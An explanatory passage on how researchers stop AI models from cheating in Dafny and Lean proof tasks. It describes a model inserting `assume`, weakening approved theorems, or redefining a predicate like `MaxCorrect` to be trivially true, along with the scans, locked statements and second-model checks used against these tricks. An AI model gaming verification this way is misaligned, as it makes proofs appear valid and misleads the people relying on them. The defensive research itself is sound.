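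Dafny has commands that bypass proof, such as `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a condition without proving it. Breen and colleagues search each file for these commands and reject any file that contains one.

A strict rule about axioms can force changes to the code. Rust's standard hash maps, which look up values by key, brought extra axioms into the Lean translation, so Serbanuta and colleagues replaced the maps with simple lists in two problems. They reviewed the changes and concluded that the results were the same, but the proofs cover only the altered programs.

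The list of axioms doesn't show whether the theorem is worth proving, because even a trivial theorem, such as 0 is at least 0, can be proved without unusual axioms.

### Fixing the statement first

If a person approves the theorem before the model starts on the proof, the model can't weaken the theorem to make the proof easier. Serbanuta and colleagues' agents could write proofs of any length, but the theorem and the machine-generated Lean code around it had to match the original byte for byte. An agent that thought a theorem was false could return it with an explanation instead of cheating or trying forever to prove it.

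The comparison has to include the definitions of predicates. Suppose a person approves a postcondition that requires `MaxCorrect`, and the model then redefines `MaxCorrect` to mean "at least 0" without changing the postcondition. Breen and colleagues' automatic comparison covers preconditions and postconditions, so it could miss this. They use a second model to look for such tricks, including predicates rewritten to be always true. Comparing the definitions exactly would be more reliable.

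An approved statement can also change in translation. Experts had reviewed the VeriContest specifications, but Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate them before turning them into Lean. A conversion program handled 768, and agents handled the other 239. Tests confirmed 658 of the restated versions. For most of the rest, the researchers relied on an agent's reviews, which covered only a sample in some groups. They found no specification that was wrong or weaker than the original.

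Once the statement is locked, any mistake in it stays. Settling unclear points before anyone writes the specification helps, and *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) tests whether clarifying questions can settle them. In one case, the original specification for averaging whole numbers accepted a wrong answer, and the version written after clarification rejected it. In two others, clarification only made the specification easier to check.

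Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their results will carry over to their customers' software. Those projects have no benchmark to supply the specifications, so somebody has to write them from scratch.
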